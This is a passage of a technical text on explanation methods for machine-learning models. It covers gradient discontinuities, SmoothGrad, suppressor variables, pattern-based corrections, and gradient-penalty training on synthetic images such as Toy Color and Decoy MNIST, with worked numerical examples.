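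max over x ≠ x′ of ‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in the components, and the denominator is ordinary distance. The last column of the table gives this ratio for our two inputs.

| Explanation | At (1.01, 1.00) | At (1.00, 1.01) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 141 |
| Simple Taylor decomposition | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) | 143 |
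| Relevance propagation | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) | 1.4 |

For the first two methods, the ratio grows without limit as the inputs approach the line x₁ = x₂ from opposite sides. For relevance propagation, it never exceeds 1.41. When the explanations are plotted as arrows, those of sensitivity analysis point right everywhere below the line and up everywhere above it. The arrows of simple Taylor decomposition point in the same directions but get longer as the larger feature grows. Those of relevance propagation turn gradually from one direction to the other.

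The pattern was similar for a network that classified handwritten digits. As Montavon and colleagues moved a "2" across the image, the network's output changed little, but the explanations from the two gradient-based methods varied strongly. The explanations from relevance propagation were reasonably continuous.

A continuous explanation can still be wrong. The function x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) also equals the larger feature. If we build a network in this form, with x₂ passing through its own ReLU unit, relevance propagation gives (0.01, 1.00) at the first input and (0, 1.01) at the second. These explanations are continuous too, but they assign nearly all the relevance to x₂, even where x₁ is larger. The gradient is the same for both networks.

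In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out that a constant explanation is the most stable but useless. They measure stability by max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation within a distance r of the input. Unlike the ratio above, max-sensitivity stays finite for ReLU gradients. The point (1.01, 1.00) is 0.007 from the border, so the gradient's max-sensitivity there is 0 for r = 0.005 and 1.41 for r = 0.01.

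### A function with many borders

The max function has only one border. In an appendix, Yeh and colleagues give a function of two features, a and b, whose gradient jumps again and again. Let n be the gap |a − b| rounded down to a whole number. Then

f(a, b) = max(a, b) − n/2 if n is even
f(a, b) = min(a, b) + (n + 1)/2 if n is odd

The published formula uses the gap itself instead of n, so it covers only whole-number gaps, but the paper's own examples need the rounding.

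At (20, 11.9), the gap is 8.1, so n is 8, the output is 20 − 4 = 16 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (20, 12.1), the gap is 7.9, so n is 7, the output is 12.1 + 4 = 16.1 and the gradient is (0, 1). The gradients at these two points are perpendicular even though the outputs differ by only 0.1.

The gradient at (20, 11.9) implies that b has no influence, yet raising b to 15.9 raises the output to 18. As b increases, the output alternately stays level for one unit and rises by one, so its average slope is ½. Yeh and colleagues therefore call the gradient unfaithful and prefer averaging it over a very large neighbourhood, which gives a value close to (0.5, 0.5).

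A little algebra supports their choice of (0.5, 0.5) for large changes. The output always lies between the average (a + b)/2 and that average plus ½, so the function is a plane with a small ripple on it, but the ripple determines the gradient. For a change in b of less than 0.1 from (20, 11.9), however, the gradient is exactly right and (0.5, 0.5) is wrong.

### SmoothGrad

The usual way to calculate such an average is SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced in *SmoothGrad*. It adds random noise to the input n times, calculates the gradient for each noisy copy and takes the mean:

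(1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(x + εᵢ)

Each component of εᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. This resembles the window that Baehrens and colleagues proposed for outliers, but with a bell curve instead of a square.

For the max function, each noisy copy contributes either (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the average simply counts how many copies fall on each side of the line. With σ = 0.1, the noise in the difference x₁ − x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.14. At (1.01, 1.00) the difference is only 0.01, so x₁ remains the larger feature in about 53% of copies, and the vector becomes (0.53, 0.47). At (1.00, 1.01) it is (0.47, 0.53). The jump has become a gradual turn, and σ controls how gradual it is:

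| σ | At (1.01, 1.00) | At (1.20, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | (1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 0.01 | (0.76, 0.24) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.92, 0.08) |
| 0.5 | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.61, 0.39) |

These are the values for infinitely many copies. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their images beyond 50 copies. But with 50 copies, the first component at (1.01, 1.00) would be 0.53 with a standard error of 0.07, so a user could easily get a vector that ranks x₂ first. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 2,500 copies.

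The method was a response to grainy explanations of image classifiers. Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed one photograph by an amount too small for a person to see. The partial derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly, although the network classified every intermediate image correctly. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values generally gave the clearest maps, though the best level depended on the image. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no correct answer to compare them with.

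### What the average explains

SmoothGrad's average gradient is the exact gradient of a blurred model, whose output at each input is the original model's average output over noisy copies of that input. SmoothGrad therefore explains the blurred model rather than the one that makes the decisions. For the max function with σ = 0.1, the blurred model outputs 1.062 at (1.01, 1.00), while the original outputs 1.010.

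*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that, with enough noisy copies, SmoothGrad gives the same vector as a simplified, unweighted LIME applied to those copies. The values 0.53 and 0.47 are therefore also the slopes of the plane that best fits the max function around (1.01, 1.00).

Agarwal and colleagues also give a limit on how fast a smoothed explanation can change, which is G/(2σ) per unit of distance if no gradient is longer than G. This limit is too low for the max function, where G is 1. With σ = 0.1 the limit would be 5, but the smoothed vector changes at a rate of 5.6 between our two inputs. Their method of proof does support a limit of G/σ, which is 10 here. Doubling the noise halves either limit, so a user can make the explanation as stable as they like just by adding noise.

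The explanation's meaning depends on the choice of σ. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that a study should report them, including the distribution of perturbations, which determines what counts as "local". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes SmoothGrad as slightly less precise locally than the plain gradient, but how much less precise depends on σ and on the size of the linear regions.

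### A fault or a true report?

The SmoothGrad paper by Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the grainy maps showed what the network was doing or only meaningless local variation. Later work has found evidence that the graininess comes from the network. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers that differed only in how sharply their units switched on. They replaced the ReLU, max(0, z), with the smooth curve ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, which approaches the ReLU as β grows. On four datasets, the plain gradients became grainier as β increased.

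They conclude that smoothing the explanation hides something real. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the model and its smoothed substitute, summed over the data. The gap is zero for the plain gradient by definition, so it isn't evidence in the gradient's favour. In experiments, they estimated the gap by the change in average graininess. This is a rough estimate, because two maps can be equally grainy and still highlight different pixels.

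For a ReLU network trained on photographs, the plain gradient had a graininess of 0.390 on the paper's scale. SmoothGrad reduced this to 0.286, an estimated gap of 0.104 between the two methods. For a network trained with β = 0.9, the plain gradient had a graininess of only 0.202, and there was no gap between it and SmoothGrad.

We have the same choice for the max function. If we write it as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) and replace the ReLU with the smooth curve for β = 12, the plain gradient at (1.01, 1.00) is (0.53, 0.47), as with SmoothGrad. The output is 1.063, almost the same as for the blurred model. But now we also use the smooth model to make decisions, so its gradient explains the model in use. Only someone who can retrain the model can do this, and the new gradient doesn't explain the original model.

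Yeh and colleagues argue that smoothing need not make an explanation less faithful. Their measure, infidelity, is the average squared error when the explanation is used to predict how the output will change with the input. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad reduced the max-sensitivity of the gradient from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. These tests used large changes to the images. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, they prove that the plain gradient has the lowest possible infidelity.

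The two findings are compatible because they concern changes of different sizes. If we raise or lower x₂ by 0.2 from (1.01, 1.00), the maximum changes by 0.19 and 0, respectively. The gradient predicts 0 both times, and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 predicts 0.094 and −0.094, which halves the average squared error. If we raise or lower x₂ by only 0.005, the maximum stays the same, as the gradient predicts, while SmoothGrad wrongly predicts a small change.

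The direction of the change also matters. The next table shows the effect of a step of length one from (1.01, 1.00), taken along each explanation or in the opposite direction.

| Explanation | Rise in output, stepping along it | Fall in output, stepping against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| SmoothGrad, (0.53, 0.47) | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The best way to raise the maximum is to put the whole step into one feature. Lowering it requires reducing both, because x₂ becomes the larger feature once x₁ has fallen by 0.01. The gradient is therefore the better guide for raising the maximum, but a very poor one for lowering it.

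A useful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly between nearby inputs. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) consider people who want to change a model's decision about them but can alter their features only by a limited amount. An explanation is useful to these people if it points towards a change that achieves their goal. Fokkema et al. prove that for some continuous models, no explanation can be both continuous and useful in this sense for every input.

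One of its examples is f(x) = x², where the user wants a larger output. The explanation should eventually point left for negative x and right for positive x. A continuous explanation must therefore be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though moving either way would help. SmoothGrad gives 2x for any amount of noise, so it fails at x = 0.

The same happens with the max function if someone can take a step of length one and needs to raise the output by 0.9. Near the line x₁ = x₂, a step almost entirely in either feature succeeds, but a diagonal step raises the maximum by only about 0.7. An explanation that turns gradually from one feature to the other must therefore pass through directions that fall short of 0.9. Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving the user a set of directions, which here would contain both (1, 0) and (0, 1). They also prove that a continuous and useful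 explanation exists when the acceptable inputs form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The inputs whose maximum is at most 0.5 form such a set, so the conflict does not arise for someone who wants to lower the output.

Even a correct gradient may reveal very little about a model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible outputs on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. They prove that gradients are not informative if we know only that the model is differentiable, even with a limit on the length of its gradients. For any finite set of other inputs, we can give the function any allowed gradient at the explained input without changing the other outputs, by reshaping it only in a neighbourhood of the explained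 input too small to contain any of them.

Gradients become informative if we know a limit on how fast they can change, or if the model is piecewise linear and we know where its linear regions are. These results concern what is possible within a class of functions, so they don't show that the gradients of typical trained networks are useless.

Günther and colleagues show that a gradient is informative, even without a general limit on how fast it changes, if it comes with a radius and a limit that holds within that radius. This suggests a remedy that needs no smoothing. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant up to the nearest border of the input's linear region, so the distance to that border can serve as the radius. For the max function, the gradient is (1, 0) at both (1.01, 1.00) and (2, 1), but the radius is 0.007 at the first input and 0.71 at the second.

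## Features that matter to the model but carry no information about the class

A linear classifier's score has the same gradient at every input, so it has none of the flat regions or sudden jumps of a ReLU network. But even this gradient can mislead a user who wants to learn about the class as well as the model, because the classifier can give a large weight to a suppressor variable. This is a feature that has no statistical relation to the class but lets the model cancel noise in another feature.

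### Cancelling a disturbance

Let z be the class, either +1 or −1, and let η be a random disturbance that is independent of the class. The classifier receives two features:

x₁ = z + η
x₂ = η

A classifier that used x₂ alone would have to guess, because x₂ contains only the disturbance. With x₁ alone, many readings are ambiguous. For example, x₁ = 0.4 could mean class +1 with a disturbance of −0.6 or class −1 with a disturbance of 1.4. With both features, the weights (1, −1) give x₁ − x₂ = z, which is always the correct class. The gradient of this score is also (1, −1), so x₂ seems to matter as much as x₁.

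*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a physiological marker that indicates it differs between the sexes. A model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease.

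The suppressor's weight can be as large as we like. If the second instrument records a tenth of the disturbance, the weights have to be (1, −10) to cancel it.

### Why the best classifier uses the suppressor

Perfect cancellation is unrealistic, so Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a noisier version:

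x₁ = z + η₁
x₂ = η₂

The two classes are equally common. The noises η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best possible classifier is linear, and its weights, scaled to unit length, are

w₁ = α and w₂ = −α · c s₁/s₂, with α = 1/√(1 + (c s₁/s₂)²)

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio c s₁/s₂ is 1.01 and the weights are (0.70, −0.71). The unit-length explanation vector equals these weights at every input, so its component for the feature with no information about the class is the larger in magnitude.

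The ratio 1.01 is the slope of the best linear prediction of η₁ from η₂. The classifier therefore uses x₂ to estimate the noise in x₁ and subtracts the estimate. This reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288. Using both features instead of only x₁ raises the classifier's accuracy from about 87% to about 97%.

For some inputs, the suppressor changes which class is more likely. At (0.5, 1), the probability of class +1 given x₁ alone is 0.78. But since x₂ = 1, the noise has probably raised x₁ by about 1, which would make the signal negative. Given both features, the probability of class +1 is only 0.03.

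The ranking of the two features depends on their units. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues warn that the suppressor can seem twice as important as the informative feature. Their example has variances of 1 and 0.15 and a correlation of −0.8, for which the formula gives weights of 0.44 for the informative feature and 0.90 for the suppressor. If we standardise the features, these become 0.62 and 0.35, and the informative feature ranks first. It does so for any choice of variances and correlation, because the ratio of the suppressor's standardised component to the informative feature's is |c|s₁/√(1 + s₁²), which is always below 1. However, the suppressor's component remains nonzero after standardising unless the noises are uncorrelated.

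### What other methods give the suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived formulas for many other explanation methods. The table shows the results of these formulas for the classifier with weights (0.70, −0.71). The last three rows are explanations for the input (0.5, 1), whose score is −0.36.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping: rise in squared error when the feature's weight becomes zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
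| Permutation importance: rise in squared error when the feature's values are shuffled | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Shapley value, absent features drawn independently | 0.35 | −0.71 |
| Shapley value, absent features drawn to fit the known ones | 0.01 | −0.37 |
| Smallest change that reaches the decision boundary | 0.25 | −0.26 |

Every method in the table gives x₂ some importance, and so does LIME, whose weights are approximately proportional to the gradient when the model is linear. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero multiply each weight by the feature's value, which gives (0.35, −0.71), the same result as the first kind of Shapley value.

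Pixel flipping and permutation importance are especially relevant because researchers also check other explanations by removing or altering highly ranked features. An explanation that highlights the suppressor, x₂, would pass such a test, because accuracy falls from 97% to 87% without it. Shuffling x₂ lowers accuracy further, to 81%, because the model then subtracts noise that belongs to a different input.

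The suppressor x₂ gets a nonzero Shapley value even when absent features are sampled conditional on the known ones. If we know only x₂ = 1, the expected score is still 0, so learning x₂ first doesn't change it. If we already know x₁ = 0.5, the expected score is 0.38, and learning x₂ lowers it to −0.36, a change of −0.74. The Shapley value is the average of the two changes, −0.37.

A few methods assign zero importance to the suppressor, x₂. The M-plot, for example, shows the average score among inputs with a particular value of x₂. When x₂ = 1, x₁ averages 1.01, so the two features' contributions to the score cancel on average. A partial dependence plot differs only in that it does not preserve the correlation between the features. It combines x₂ = 1 with values of x₁ from the whole dataset, which average 0, so its value is −0.71.

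### The pattern method

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, proposed a way to correct the weights of a linear model. A weight vector describes how to combine the features to recover the class. Their pattern describes the reverse relationship, how each feature varies with the model's output. Component j of the pattern is the covariance between feature j and the score w·x, so the whole pattern is

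a = Cov(x) w

where Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the data. This is also the steepest direction under the covariance-based measure of length described earlier.

In the Gaussian problem, x₁ has a variance of 1.8, of which 1 comes from the class and 0.8 from the noise. The covariance of x₁ and x₂ is 0.506, and the pattern is

a₁ = 1.8 × 0.703 − 0.506 × 0.711 = 0.91
a₂ = 0.506 × 0.703 − 0.5 × 0.711 = 0

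The second component is zero for any variances and correlation, because

a₂ = w₁ · c s₁s₂ + w₂ · s₂² = α c s₁s₂ − α (c s₁/s₂) s₂² = 0

The classifier subtracts from x₁ the part that can be predicted from x₂. The remaining noise and the class are both uncorrelated with x₂, so the score is too.

This argument requires the model to use the suppressor optimally. A classifier with weights (1, 0) ignores x₂, but its pattern, (1.8, 0.51), has a nonzero component for x₂. The same fault appeared in the earlier example of a model that ignored temperature. A nonzero component can therefore mean either that the feature is informative or that the model has failed to cancel noise.

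Which vector is more useful depends on the purpose. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues consider a surgeon who needs to know where a cognitive function originates in order to decide where to remove brain tissue. A decoder of brain activity may give weight to a site that records only noise, and that site would be the wrong place to operate.

Another remedy is to whiten the features before training, which replaces them with uncorrelated mixtures that each have a variance of 1. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines whether this removes the influence of suppressors, including in a two-feature classification problem. In the Gaussian problem, the result depends on the type of whitening. Symmetric whitening treats both features alike and gives unit-length weights of (0.93, −0.36), compared with (0.88, −0.47) for standardised features, so the suppressor's component shrinks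 but remains. Another type only rescales x₂ and replaces x₁ with a multiple of x₁ − 1.01x₂. The weight on x₂ is then zero, but only because the new first feature already corrects for x₂.

### A suppressor among interacting features

The pattern method gives one explanation for the whole dataset, so it can't show how importance varies between inputs. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, illustrate the harder case with an XOR problem, in which the class depends on whether two signals have the same sign. The seedlings have the same structure. Let s₁ and s₂ now stand for a seedling's true temperature and water, and suppose that a disturbance d raises the temperature reading and lowers the water reading. A third instrument records the disturbance:

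x₁ = s₁ + d
x₂ = s₂ − d
x₃ = d

The score (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) removes the disturbance and equals s₁s₂, the original seedling score. Its gradient is

(x₂ + x₃, x₁ − x₃, x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃) = (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂)

The table gives this gradient for four seedlings.

| True signals (s₁, s₂) | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| (2, −0.5) | −0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

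The suppressor, x₃, has no influence when the signals are equal. When they have opposite signs, its component is as large as the other two combined. Averaged over normally distributed signals with equal variances, the absolute component for x₃ is √2 times that for x₁ or x₂.

To see why, suppose that x₃ rises by t while the other readings stay the same. The model then subtracts t too much from x₁ and adds t too much to x₂, so the score becomes

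(s₁ − t)(s₂ + t) = s₁s₂ + t(s₁ − s₂) − t²

When the two signals are equal, the middle term disappears and only the t² term remains. The gradient is zero at (1, 1), but an error in x₃ of more than 1 in either direction would still change the label.

### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues extend the pattern method to single predictions with a procedure called PatternLocal. It starts with a linear approximation of the model around the input, such as the gradient or the coefficients from LIME. It then takes the training data, gives more weight to points near the input, and calculates the output of the linear approximation for each point. Finally, it regresses each feature on these outputs. The result for feature j is

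aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, w·x) / (Var(w·x) + λ)

where w contains the weights of the linear approximation, and λ is a penalty that stabilises the estimate when there are few nearby points. The procedure uses the approximation's output instead of the true labels because an explanation based on the labels would describe the task and not the model.

In the XOR problem, the covariance of x₃ with the linear approximation is

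Var(d) · (w₁ − w₂ + w₃)

The bracket equals s₂ − s₁ + (s₁ − s₂) = 0, so x₃ gets zero importance. The other components are proportional to w₁ and w₂. PatternLocal therefore gives (s₂, s₁, 0), which matches the gradient for the original seedlings without the disturbance. In a simulation with 2,500 samples, Gjølbye and colleagues found that PatternLocal gave x₃ almost no importance on average, while the gradient, LIME and KernelSHAP (a regression-based version of SHAP) gave it substantial importance.

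The derivation uses the covariance of the whole dataset, so it is exact only when the neighbourhood is very wide. Suppose the disturbance has a variance of 1 and the weights follow a bell curve of width h around the input. For the seedling at (1, −1), the absolute ratio of the suppressor's component to that of either signal is 2/(1 + h²). This is 0.02 for h = 10, 0.2 for h = 3 and 1 for h = 1. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the ratio approaches 2, its value for the plain gradient. In a very small neighbourhood, the bell curve determines the spread of the weighted points, so the correlations that the method relies on disappear. A wide neighbourhood removes the suppressor from the explanation but makes the explanation less local.

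### The XAI-TRIS benchmark

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, introduced a benchmark of synthetic images for measuring how often explanations highlight uninformative features. Gjølbye and colleagues used 40,000 images per dataset, each 64 pixels wide and high, from three classification tasks. The images contain tetrominoes, shapes made from four squares, against a noisy background:

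- In the linear task, one class has a T-shape near the top left and the other has an L-shape near the bottom right.
- In the XOR task, every image has both shapes, and the class depends on whether their brightness has the same sign.
- In the third task, the class depends on which shape appears, but the shape can be anywhere and in any of four orientations.

The background noise is either independent for each pixel or smoothed so that nearby pixels are correlated. Smoothing creates suppressors, because a network can use background pixels to estimate the noise that covers a shape. The correct explanation contains only the pixels of the shapes.

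Gjølbye and colleagues measured errors in two ways. The earth mover's distance is the average distance that importance would have to move to match the correct answer, divided by the largest distance between two pixels. The importance mass error is the share of importance that lies outside the correct pixels. It does not penalise an explanation for omitting some correct pixels, since a network may need only part of a shape.

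PatternLocal performed significantly better than all other methods in the XOR and moving-shapes tasks, except when the moving shapes had a correlated background. In that case, it did no better than two simple edge filters, which highlight sharp changes in brightness without using the network. When Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with correlated noise in another XOR experiment, every method except PatternLocal got worse.

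Each method's settings were tuned to minimise its error against the correct explanations on a validation set. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, while the plain gradient had none. A user with real data has no correct explanations to guide the choice of neighbourhood width, so PatternLocal's advantage could be smaller in practice.

Results were mixed on a second benchmark, where a network has to distinguish regular from irregular artificial lesions in real brain scans. PatternLocal and LIME explained the network in terms of larger patches of the image, called superpixels. In the table, lower values are better, and the last two columns include only importance values above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

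| Method | Distance, all values | Mass error, all values | Distance, above 0.9 | Mass error, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

With all values included, PatternLocal did worse than the gradient and even the edge filter. Gjølbye and colleagues consider it more realistic to compare only values above 0.9, because users look mainly at the most important patches. In that comparison, PatternLocal had the smallest distance, but integrated gradients had a much lower mass error. That error varied greatly between images. PatternLocal's improvement over LIME is clearer than its improvement over gradients.

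The success of edge filters suggests that some explanations may respond more to the image than to what the network has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the data: one with a watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, one with it on half of each, and one without it. The watermark was informative about the class only in the first version, and in the second it could act as a suppressor. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark, since their area under the curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it was equally common in both classes.

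Five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, gave the watermark area much more importance whenever a watermark was present. The watermark's presence explained more than 45% of the variance in the area's relative importance, while its informativeness during training explained at most 3%. The result held even for networks trained without watermarks. High importance is therefore poor evidence that a feature was informative. The explanations may still describe the networks correctly, however, because an unfamiliar watermark can affect a network's output.

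### Explaining the model or the data

Wilming, Budding and colleagues argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the class. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues call this the statistical association property and consider it necessary for many uses of explanations (*Explainable AI needs formalization*, 2026). For example, an explanation that marks a suppressor as important would mislead a scientist looking for causes of a disease. It would also mislead a patient who tried to improve their health by changing the suppressor, since this could change the model's prediction without affecting the disease.

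They also argue that nobody can interpret a model's weights without knowing how the features are related. Suppose x₁ tends to be high in class +1, x₂ tends to be high in class −1, and their noise is independent and equally strong. The best weights are again proportional to (1, −1), but now a high x₂ is evidence for class −1. A method that uses only the model must give x₂ the same importance here as in the example with the disturbance, where x₂ is uninformative.

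But a user may need to know which features the model depends on, even if they carry no information about the class. If the instrument that measures x₂ in the Gaussian problem breaks and always reads zero, the classifier's accuracy falls from 97% to 87%. This risk is visible in the gradient but not in a pattern that gives x₂ zero importance. The gradient also correctly gives x₂ importance at the input (0.5, 1), where lowering x₂ far enough would change the predicted label.

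Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two kinds of Shapley value in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* and argue that the choice between them depends on the application. Interventional values draw absent features independently of the known ones, while observational values draw them conditionally on the known ones. Using each kind to rank the features in a model of loan defaults, the researchers set each applicant's most important features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell far more with the interventional ranking, because interventional values give importance only to features that the model uses.

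The observational values did better when Chen and colleagues searched for genes that affect a simulated drug response. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes, made the response depend on 40 of them, and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The observational values shared credit within each group and recovered more of the 40 genes. Observational values can even give importance to a feature that the model never receives, as happened with body mass index in a mortality model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also distinguishes between being true to the model and true to the data.

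Being "true to the data" in this sense doesn't solve the suppressor problem. In the Gaussian problem, the observational values for the input (0.5, 1) were 0.01 for the informative feature and −0.37 for the suppressor. These values account for the correlations in the data but violate the statistical association property.

Part of the disagreement concerns what it means to change a feature. In the example without noise, raising x₂ by 1 while keeping x₁ fixed, as a faulty instrument could, lowers the score by 1, and the gradient describes this change. But if the disturbance itself rises by 1, both readings rise and the score stays the same. Both descriptions are correct. Because of the second case, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues question whether such a model really "uses" the suppressor. They accept that there can be several notions of a correct explanation, and that a developer who wants to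 remove unused inputs needs to know which features the model uses.

The statistical association property has its own problem with interacting features. In the seedling problem, neither temperature nor water alone predicts whether a seedling will thrive, but together they determine the label. Requiring an important feature to be related to the class by itself would exclude both. PatternLocal gives both of them importance in the XOR version, so it violates the property as well.

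Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, acknowledge that looking at each feature separately is not enough. They argue that distinguishing suppressors from useful interactions requires knowledge of causes. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The patient's glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes, and 15% of patients have the disease.

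A glucose level of 130 implies a 99% probability of diabetes if breakfast contained 20 grams of carbohydrate, but less than 0.1% if it contained 100 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Observational Shapley values therefore give carbohydrate a negative influence, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes. The best classifier's gradient with respect to carbohydrate is negative for the same reason.

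Martin and Haufe's alternative, cc-Shapley, treats the other features as if someone had set them by intervention. An artificially set glucose level reveals nothing about diabetes, so carbohydrate has nothing to explain away and gets a value of zero, while glucose keeps its importance. The calculation requires a causal diagram of the features and the class, which is often unavailable. It also uses the expected class instead of a trained model's output, so it would not show that a classifier could misdiagnose a patient whose breakfast was recorded incorrectly.

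## Images with planted decision rules

Experimenters can use small artificial images to test whether gradients reveal the rule that a network has learned. They decide which pixels determine the label, make the others irrelevant, train a network and check where its gradients are largest. If two planted rules predict the label equally well, accuracy can't show which one the network uses, but a good explanation can.

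### The Toy Color images

Ross and colleagues made images of 5 by 5 pixels in which each pixel has one of four colours. Every image in the first class follows two rules: its four corners all have the same colour, and the three middle pixels of its top row all have different colours. Images in the second class break both rules. A network can therefore classify every image by checking the corners, the three top-row pixels or a mixture of the two, and the other 18 pixels are irrelevant.

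The network had 75 inputs (red, green and blue values for each pixel) and two hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU units. For each image, the researchers marked the gradient components that were at least 67% as large as the largest one. These were in the corners, and so were the six features that LIME ranked highest. The network learned the corner rule every time they retrained it from new random weights.

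The two methods agree, but that doesn't prove them right. If both had highlighted the top row instead, the picture would have looked just as sensible, and the network's accuracy would have been the same.

### Making the network switch rules

Ross and colleagues then used the gradients to change the network. They added a penalty to the training loss:

λ Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_k(xₙ) )²

Here p_k(xₙ) is the predicted probability of class k for image n. A_nd is 1 if an annotator has marked feature d of that image as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The penalty therefore shrinks the gradient only at the marked features. A strength of λ = 1,000 made the penalty about as large as the ordinary loss for wrong answers. A much stronger penalty far outweighs the ordinary loss, and the network does no better than guessing.

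Suppose a logistic classifier has the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the readings of the two thermometers and always agree. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) then give identical predictions on the data. A penalty on the gradient for the first thermometer is proportional to w₁², so training moves to (0, 2) without losing accuracy.

When Ross and colleagues penalised the gradients at the corners, the large gradient components moved to the top row. With weaker penalties or fewer annotations, the network learned a hybrid of the two rules. Across 1,000 test images, the shares of large components in the two areas almost always added up to 1, even during this transition. The switch took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough when every training batch included annotated images.

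The switch is stronger evidence than a plausible picture, because an edge filter can produce a plausible picture without using the network. Suppressing the filter's output, however, would not make the network learn a different rule. If the corner gradients were unrelated to the corner rule, penalising them should not have led the network to a rule it never found in ordinary training.

The evidence is still partly circular, because Ross and colleagues used gradients both to cause the switch and to detect it. Both rules held in the test images, so they could not confirm the switch from accuracy. Testing on images that follow only one rule would be more direct.

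Two other results depend less on gradients. When the researchers penalised every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. Penalising the corners instead lowered accuracy until there were enough training images. The top-row rule may simply be harder to learn, since its three pixels can differ in 24 ways, while the four corners can match in only 4.

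The second result comes from a procedure that needs no annotations. It trains networks in sequence, penalising each one wherever the gradients of the earlier networks were largest. The first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy gradients and performed no better than chance, as expected if only two rules exist. However, Ross and colleagues warn that the penalty alone may have been strong enough to spoil the third network's accuracy.

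This procedure can also miss rules. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) gives an example with two features, which are both positive in one class and both negative in the other. Either feature alone is enough to separate the classes. But if the first network uses both equally, the procedure penalises both from then on and never finds the two simpler rules that use one feature each.

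### Clues that fail at test time

Ross and colleagues built two other datasets in which a misleading clue predicts the class during training but not during testing, so test accuracy does reveal which rule the network has learned.

Decoy MNIST adds a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of each handwritten digit image in MNIST. In the training images, the square's shade is 255 − 25y for the digit y, so the shade alone identifies the digit. In the test images, the shade is random. A network trained on these images classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. The same kind of network had scored 98% in training and 96% in testing on the ordinary digits.

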